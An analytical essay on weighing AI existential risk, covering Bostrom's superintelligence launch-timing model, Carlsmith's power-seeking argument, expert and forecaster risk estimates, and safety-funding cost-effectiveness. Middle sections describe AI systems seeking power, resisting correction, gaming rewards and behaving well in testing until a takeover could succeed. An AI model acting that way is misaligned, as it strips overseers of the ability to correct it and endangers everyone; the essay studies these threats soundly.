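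Bostrom (2026), whose earlier work did much to make existential risk a priority, takes this line of thought further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but refusing it means dying a little later. Similarly, about 170,000 people already die every day, and a superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) that shared human aims might cure ageing.

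Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, he supposes, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

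(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The result depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x would have to be below about 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, however, and waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer. In Bostrom's next model, people face a yearly death rate m₀ before the launch and a lower rate m₁ after it, while safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate r. People may also discount later years of life at a rate ρ. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit from it. It follows from his equations that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

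(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r + ρ).

If m₀ is 2.5%, there is no discounting, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this comes to about 19%. In the model, launching is therefore better than waiting even when there is still nearly a one-in-five chance that everyone will die. The table shows some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk if launched now | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting |
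|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | None | None |
| 1% | 50% | None | 29.1 years |
| 1% | 80% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 10% | 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 80% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |

A short wait removes most of the danger if safety work is fast, but if it is very slow, waiting may achieve too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries a successful launch could bring more than the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would take away. This effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better, since impatient people want to reach it sooner.

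Bostrom also expects safety work to speed up once developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. A few months at that stage may achieve more than years of earlier work. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it fully. Giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. A separate breakthrough against ageing would favour a later launch.

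Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He also says it does not by itself support any policy, because nobody can simply pick a launch date. Trying to impose a pause might move the work to the military or to less careful countries, or lead to a permanent ban. A badly timed pause could also make the public less willing to accept a later, more useful one.

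### Objections to Bostrom's model

The death rate in the model is too high for the near future. At 2.5% a year, about 200 million people would die in the first year of waiting. But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population. Although people have an average of 40 years left, fewer than one in 40 die each year now, because most people are young and their deaths are decades away. With the lower rate, the risk at which it is best to launch falls from 19% to about 6%, but it would rise again as today's population aged. For a starting risk of 20%, the best wait would be several years instead of eight months. The trade-off remains, but far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies.

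In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström raises broader objections. He calls the restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause, which lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions readers may draw. He also objects that the model includes how long and how well people live but leaves out most of what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

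The point about preferences is the strongest objection, because it applies even if only existing people matter. Many of them want their grandchildren to have children, or want humanity to continue, and extinction would defeat those wishes. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, since the young want their parents to live and the old want their grandchildren to live. Nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to survive. Bostrom has since said that he does not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, and studies it as one part of a more complicated view.

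Another reader imagined a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be the same as with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years, so the simple model rates the two launches equally. Yet most people would find the first launch monstrous, and anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the second one worse, because it would probably leave no survivors. The reader added that launching can also be optimal at high risk under the later models. With a starting risk of 50% and safety work that removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%.

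Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies on something other than expected years of life. Anyone who uses it to reject the comparison has to admit that the same kind of consideration might count against launching.

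The model also omits outcomes worse than death. If a badly designed superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, could keep others alive in misery, a failed launch might be worse for them than losing their remaining 40 years.

### Barnett's case for acceleration

Bostrom leaves open what would follow if future generations counted. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) argues that they should make little difference. He points out that AI systems that destroyed humanity, unlike an asteroid, would probably build a civilisation of their own. That would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but the future would still be inhabited.

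Barnett therefore weighs the danger to those eight billion people against what AI could do for them. In most extinction scenarios, AI becomes extraordinarily capable, and he argues that such systems could also cure diseases and make people much richer. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime, and faster medical progress might have saved them.

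Like Greaves's point about the replacement of humans, this claim about the future depends on what the successors would be like. Barnett thinks it is confused to suppose that only biological minds can matter. He adds that a delay would have to change the far future permanently, not just postpone a transition to AI control that will happen anyway. But anyone unsure whether the successors would have lives worth living still has a reason to avoid replacement, and the number of lives at stake could make that reason strong.

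Barnett's case for acceleration also depends on the empirical claims that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly lower the risk. He supports the second claim by observing that cars, aeroplanes and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems that appeared. One commenter replied that such gradual learning is harder when the technology changes very fast, which is a reason against speeding it up. The comparison also holds only if the first serious failure leaves people able to learn from it, which is the point in dispute about superintelligence.

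### Why spending is easier to justify than delay

On a person-affecting view, safety spending costs money, but delaying advanced AI may lead to deaths that it would have prevented. If AI would prevent every death from the moment of its launch, about 62 million people, or 0.8% of the world's population, would die because of a one-year delay. The delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points to save more lives than were lost. If AI would prevent only half of those deaths, 0.4 points would be enough. Barnett's one-year delay easily passes this test, but his ten-year delay does not.

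If future generations count, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify a delay. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, lowering the risk by only about 0.00006 percentage points would justify a year's delay, even at the loss of 62 million lives. Two people could therefore agree about the dangers of AI and how much a pause would reduce them, but disagree about whether to pause because they give different weight to future lives.

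They could more easily agree to pay for safety research, because it can also bring a successful launch closer. In Bostrom's model with no discounting and a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years if researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If more money let them remove half of it each year, the best wait would fall to 3.9 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 3%.

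## How likely an AI catastrophe is thought to be

Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are judgements, because there are no past cases to count. Some people split a possible catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each one and multiply. Surveys and forecasting panels usually ask for an overall probability. The estimates range from less than 1% to about 50%, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions. Some critics think nobody should give a number at all.

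### The argument from power-seeking

The best-developed argument for expecting a catastrophe is that very capable AI systems might take power from people and keep it. Carlsmith (2021) set out this argument step by step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* while working at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

The argument begins with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, using an accurate picture of the world that includes what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build such systems, because many valuable jobs seem to require both planning and an accurate picture of the world.

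The systems' goals may then differ from those their developers intended. Developers reward behaviour they can measure, which is not always the behaviour they want. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes an agent rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

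Almost any goal gives a system some reason to gain power. Money, computers and influence help with curing diseases as well as with winning wars, and a system has reason to avoid being switched off because it could then do neither. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. A system could therefore come into conflict with people without hating them or wanting power for its own sake.

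Finally, people would have to fail to stop it. A system with plans of its own might resist correction, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. The system could behave well in testing, and long after its release, until its plans had a good chance of success. Developers who took more care might also fall behind less careful rivals. But Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings.

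### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith gave each of six steps a probability, assuming each time that the earlier steps had happened:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

This is Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. In the table below, the third column gives the total if one step were certain and his other figures stayed the same. The last two columns describe imaginary readers, one less worried than Carlsmith and one more worried.

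| Step | Carlsmith | Total if this step were certain | Less worried reader | More worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% | 50% | 90% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% | 60% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% | 20% | 70% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% | 40% | 80% |
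| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 12.8% | 20% | 70% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 90% | 95% |
| **Total** | **5.1%** | | **0.4%** | **30%** |

Both readers stay within a factor of two of Carlsmith on every step, yet their totals differ by a factor of 70 because the modest differences between them all run in the same direction and compound. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

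Being certain that powerful AI will arrive raises Carlsmith's total only from 5% to 8%. The total depends much more on how hard it is to make such systems safe and whether people can recover from early failures. Of Carlsmith's estimates, the one for when such AI will arrive has also held up best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of its regular panel of AI experts on artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 75% chance that this happens by 2065. Together these imply about a 60% chance by 2065, close to Carlsmith's 65% for a similar milestone by 2070.

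Splitting an estimate into many steps can make the result too low. Someone who is reluctant to call any step more than 90% likely will get a lower result just by adding steps. People may also underestimate the later steps because they fail to imagine a world in which the earlier ones have already happened. As a check, Carlsmith tried a version with three steps and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. His figure leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people misusing AI, so the total risk from AI would be higher even if all his inputs were right.

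### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The most widely quoted survey figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. In 2023 it asked for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some gave very high probabilities. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but was still preparing the results in October 2025.

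People who fear AI may be more likely to fill in such a survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it wrote to about 20,000 authors without mentioning risk, and 2,778 took part. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result, but it also means many answers came from people who had barely considered the question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, likewise found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety. AI Impacts itself treats the answers as rough estimates, but they do show that some people who work in AI are worried.

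The answer can vary greatly depending on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to nearly the same question was 50.5%. Asking more respondents does not help if they all draw on the same opinions. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question to 241 AI models, but their answers probably reflect their training data, including earlier expert polls.

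Superforecasters are people with excellent records of forecasting events within a few years, mostly in world politics. In 2022, 80 of them and 89 experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they made forecasts and discussed them over several months. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that even after these discussions, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while experts on AI put it at 3%.

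The institute's current panel made newer forecasts in May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert sees a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant. The median estimate is 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

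The same experts estimated how much of the total risk of catastrophe comes from AI. The median answer was about two-thirds if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Someone who wants above all to prevent catastrophes might therefore put AI first in the rapid scenario but have good reason to focus on other risks in the slow one.

Other estimates use different thresholds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. A later version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus as of March 2026.

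| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | AI experts | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% (median) |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, March 2026 | Metaculus users | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% (mean) |
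| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Dangerous AI capabilities cause, for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

The 21.5% in the last row is compatible with a very small risk of extinction. A million deaths, about one person in 8,000, would meet the threshold, and so could a purely financial disaster. Using this figure in Greaves and MacAskill's argument about future generations would overstate the argument's strength many times over.

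Prominent individuals often give higher numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10% (Slashdot, *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'*, 2026). The same month, the researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). These people know the technology well, but the press quotes them because their views are striking, so they are a poor guide to what experts in general think. Views on policy can't be converted into probabilities either. More than half the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving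 systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026), but a person could want that whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

### Whether useful power means a takeover

Thorstad argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence is strong enough to support a prediction of catastrophe. He agrees that power would help agents achieve many different goals, but says it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

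A system whose developers get its goals slightly wrong will not necessarily try to take over. One that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea, for example, would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. To attempt a takeover, a system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or value something else so much that nothing could outweigh it. Thorstad points out that the agents in the tomato and key examples were very simple. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on the grounds that the aim was to save lives.

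That exchange shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of how a system would act with real power and something to gain. Experiments on older models from Anthropic give Thorstad better support. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. But training on cases closely resembling the test improved the test score and not the results of separate audits. Jack Lindsey wrote in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". People who fear power-seeking can cite these results, because they show that a system may behave well where developers have trained it and badly elsewhere.

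Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified example of the model, an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three places and settle in whichever it likes best. Each of these four outcomes has a different value, and each way of assigning the values to the outcomes gives a different version of the agent. The best outcome is in the room for three quarters of these versions, so most of them will avoid shutting down.

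Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep but never leave. Dreamland offers the most options, so Turner's reasoning implies that most agents would go there. If real agents would do so, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If they would instead avoid Dreamland because counting sheep is little different from being switched off, the number of options doesn't predict what agents will do.

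His deeper objection is that developers do not choose values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but it is not luck that most people would rather help. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also complained that such arguments often imagine agents clever enough to defeat humanity but unable to understand why they shouldn't. A defender of these arguments can answer that understanding morality is different from caring about it, since a fraudster can know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. Thorstad accepts the distinction but says that defenders have to argue that AI systems will lack the motivation to act morally, rather than assume it.

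These objections are strong against the view that a takeover is the normal result of building very capable AI, but weaker against an estimate of 5%. Carlsmith's argument requires only some of the systems in use to seek power on a large scale, and his figures already allow for a good chance that none will. Thorstad mainly criticizes two steps in that argument, whether safe systems are hard to build and whether the systems in use will seek power. If his criticism persuaded someone to lower both probabilities to 10%, Carlsmith's overall estimate would fall to 0.2%. But Thorstad does not calculate how far they should fall, and showing that an argument for a catastrophe is weak does not show that the catastrophe is very unlikely.

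### How fast AI research is moving

The expert panel's estimate is five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, so evidence about the pace of research should change the probability. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published such evidence in November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal company data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this information could help other developers speed up.

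Suppose, for simplicity, that progress by 2030 will be either slow or rapid in the panel's sense. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance should put the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

If METR's findings raised that figure from 20% to 60%, the risk would rise to 6.8%. But such a large increase may be unjustified, because the rapid scenario also requires AI to match the best humans at physical work and poorly specified tasks.

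Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan stress this difference in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they do not assume that automation would lead to superintelligence, and they think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They therefore favour reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

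If they are right, people may have years to notice failures before they hand over anything vital to AI, which would lower the 40% chance Carlsmith gives to early failures growing into permanent disempowerment. But slow adoption outside AI companies would offer less protection if the dangerous systems were working inside those companies, which already use AI in their own research.

### Which disagreements new evidence could settle

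Disputes about what AI can do often end quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts thought AI was at least 81% likely to solve one by 2040, and another quarter put the chance at 30% or less. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year an AI model would complete 80% of software tasks that take a human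 expert 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour, because a system waiting for a better opportunity to pursue its own aims would do as well in safety tests as one that shared its developers' aims. Passing these tests can reassure a careful sceptic only if researchers can also detect hidden aims, for instance by examining a system's internal workings. Researchers would learn much more from catching an AI system deceiving its developers in pursuit of power than from seeing one pass another test.

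Even strong evidence may leave people with very different estimates of the risk. Suppose researchers observe something that is five times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Each group should then multiply its odds of extinction by five, which would raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to about 1.9% and the AI experts' from 3% to about 13%. The estimates would still differ by a factor of about seven. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two sides were even further apart, at 0.12% and 20%.

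Events can also show whether governments respond to warnings. The expert panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not meet the panel's definition, because the company had already released the models, but it showed that a government can act quickly against a commercial system. It did not show whether people could regain control of a system that resisted them. No experiment can establish that permanent rule by AI would be an existential catastrophe, since that depends partly on what makes a future good.

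How much these disagreements matter depends on the argument for priority. Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which is less than the superforecasters' estimate for extinction alone. Someone who values the future as they do can therefore accept the superforecasters' estimate and still reach their conclusion. For someone who counts only people now alive, the choice of forecast may determine whether the argument succeeds. Spread evenly to 2100, a 0.38% risk of extinction is about 0.05 percentage points per decade, or about 4 million expected deaths per decade. The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley would spend on AI safety and governance could pass their test for government spending by removing about 2% of one decade's risk. To save lives as cheaply as mosquito nets do, at about $4,000 per life, it would have to remove about 60%.

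## What extra money or work achieves compared with other causes

Whether a donor should put AI first depends on how much the next billion dollars would reduce the danger from AI and how much good the same money could do elsewhere. The comparison is simplest for a donor who counts only people alive today and values them equally.

### The break-even point

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the cost of saving a life at $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with cash incentives for vaccination and $5,500 with mosquito nets. At a round $5,000, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. An AI catastrophe might kill all 8 billion, so to do as much good, the same sum spent on AI safety must lower the chance of that catastrophe by

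200,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 40,000,

or 0.0025 percentage points. The choice of charity makes little difference. The cheapest of the four gives 1 in 28,000 and the dearest 1 in 44,000.

The lower the estimate of the risk, the larger the share of it the billion must remove. That share is one part in 2,000 for an estimate of 5% and about one part in 150 for the superforecasters' 0.38%.

AI safety is as cost-effective as the charities if $400 billion removes one percentage point of risk. *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* used older figures and arrived at $234 billion. Its author thought that much money could lower total existential risk from Ord's estimate of 16% to 15%, because the world was then spending less than $300 million a year on the top priorities. If that is right, and early money does more than later money, the first few billions should easily beat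 the charities. But the author's view is a guess about a programme hundreds of times larger than any that had been tried.

If half the money is wasted, the other half has to produce the whole reduction, so the useful projects must reduce the risk by 1 in 20,000 per billion dollars spent on them. If only a tenth of the money does any good, they must reduce it by 1 in 4,000.

If we count future lives, the money can reduce existential risk by less and still match other causes. How much less depends on how safe later centuries will be. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, a reduction of 1 in 500 million is enough. In Thorstad's model, where every century carries a 20% risk, surviving this one is worth only 50 billion lives, so the money must reduce the risk by 1 in 250,000.

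One commenter on *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* argues that short timelines also favour AI safety. If everyone will die in five years, a child who survives malaria gains five years instead of about 40, which makes health charity one-eighth as cost-effective. But the eightfold drop assumes that extinction is certain. If the chance of extinction in five years is 10%, the expected benefit to the child falls by only about 9%.

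The health figures are uncertain too. GiveWell (2026) calls its estimates "extremely rough" and warns readers not to take them literally. They are also averages over grants from 2022 to 2024, and saving another life may cost more. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) reports that GiveWell has lowered its minimum standard from eight to six times the good done by giving cash to poor people. If the cost of saving a life rose by a third as a result, the break-even point would fall to about 1 in 53,000.

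Still, the charities have much better evidence than work on preventing extinction, which nobody can test in a trial. One programme that GiveWell recommends gives infants in Burkina Faso the antibiotic azithromycin, which reduced child deaths by about 14% in a large randomised trial.

### How much money and how many people

Spending on AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical research, security and bringing new people into the field. The funder expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $160 million for a new alignment research organisation, its largest AI safety grant so far. The *AI safety funder bulletin*'s best guesses for eleven funders add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting.

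The number of people has grown more slowly. In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy and related work. The number of technical staff had been rising by about a fifth each year. These figures leave out many academics and Chinese research groups. They may soon be out of date, since research fellowships are expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026.

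When funding triples but the number of staff does not, some of the extra money pays for higher salaries and more computing power. This may be worthwhile but probably achieves less than the money spent on hiring the first researchers. Coefficient Giving says there are not enough people to work on all the promising projects.

The field is still small compared with climate philanthropy or AI spending as a whole. Philanthropists spent $9–15 billion on climate change in 2023, according to Coefficient Giving. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* cites a projection of $2.52 trillion for all AI spending worldwide in 2026. That is over a thousand times what the listed funders expect to give, although AI companies also pay for their own safety work.

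*The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, and calls the underinvestment "colossal". It bases that judgement on how much consumption society should give up to guarantee that AI is safe, which in one scenario is almost all of it. But money can't buy that guarantee, and the amount society should give up for it doesn't show what a donor's next billion would achieve.

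### Estimates of the risk removed per dollar

Nobody has measured how much AI risk a dollar removes. The published figures are guesses, targets or assumptions, and they differ by a factor of 10,000. An online post, *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, gives the most detailed recent guesses, covering both grants to nonprofits and a plan to buy computing power for AI systems to do safety research later.

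| Source | What the figure is | Risk removed by $1 billion, in percentage points | Multiple of break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill | Assumption about AI safety work | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| Commenter on *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* | Target of a proposed fund | At least 0.01 | At least 4 |
| *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* | Guess for buying computing power | 0.04 | 16 |
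| *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* | Guess for grants to nonprofits | 0.15 | 60 |
| Commenter on *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* | Guess for work to slow AI down | 10 | 4,000 |

Greaves and MacAskill's assumption fails the test. Under it, $1 billion would save 80,000 present lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, so their argument depends on counting future generations. The highest estimate can apply only to the first few grants, because at that rate $2 billion would remove 20 percentage points of risk, which is more than many people think there is.

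Even the 60-fold advantage might not last. If each doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk, the effect of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* suggests that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors may hold about $400 billion for philanthropy and could spend a tenth of it each year, though both figures are highly uncertain. If all $40 billion a year went to AI safety, that would be 25 times the post's estimate for 2026, and the advantage would fall from 60-fold to 2.4-fold.

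*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, an online post from 2023, estimates the effect of one more worker. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, equivalent to 8,000 present lives. One of the post's models assumes that 100,000 people working on AI safety would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, with each doubling of the workforce contributing equally. If n people already work in the field, one more removes about

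0.20 / (n × ln 100,000).

With 350 people, roughly the size of the field in 2023, that comes to nearly 50 microdooms. With 1,100 people it comes to about 16, so the field's growth has cut the estimate by two-thirds. Sixteen microdooms would still equal saving about 126,000 people alive today, which would cost over $600 million through health charities.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the ideal workforce could lower the risk by 20 points. If it could lower the risk by only 0.2 points, one more person would save about 1,260 lives. The charities could save that many for $6 million, which is not far above what a research career might cost. Commenters added that other people would eventually have made many of the same discoveries, and that a few researchers probably produce most of the value.

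One of them also cited Holden Karnofsky, who argued in 2011 while at GiveWell that when a very high estimate has little evidence behind it, a careful donor should assume that much of the advantage is error. Suppose a donor expects AI safety to do about as well as health charity, then reads the 60-fold estimate. If the donor trusts both equally and averages them on a logarithmic scale, the advantage shrinks to about 8 times. If the new estimate gets a tenth of the weight, the advantage shrinks to about 1.5 times.

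More sophisticated models still rely on judgement. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats safety knowledge as a stock that lowers the hazard from AI as it accumulates, but its numerical results are based on judgements about risk rather than measured effects of research. If we count only people alive today, the case for prioritising AI safety over the best health charities is plausible but depends on guesses.

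### Whether safety work can backfire

All these figures rest on the assumption that a failed safety project has no effect. But some critics think safety work has made the danger worse. For example, safety researchers helped develop methods for training models to follow instructions, and the same methods made chatbots good enough to sell.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* traces a chain of events that began when effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, ranked AI safety as a top cause. People who agreed joined AI companies, some of which became enormously valuable. Those employees' wealth now supports organisations that evaluate the same companies. An evaluator whose donors' fortunes depend on a company may find it harder to ask whether the company should stop.

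Safety research can also lend companies legitimacy. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that it lets companies appear responsible while they avoid answering for harms they cause today. A commenter on *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* has a similar worry from the opposite side of the debate, and expects most donations from Anthropic's shareholders to fund inoffensive research that won't prevent extinction. Another commenter points out that Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if its main rivals verifiably did the same.

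Even a moderate chance of harm can reverse the comparison with health charity. Suppose a $1 billion programme will either lower the risk by 0.02 percentage points or raise it by the same amount. If the chance of success is 60%, the expected reduction is

0.6 × 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.004 points,

which is above the break-even point of 0.0025. If the chance of success is 55%, the expected reduction is 0.002 points, and the charities do better.

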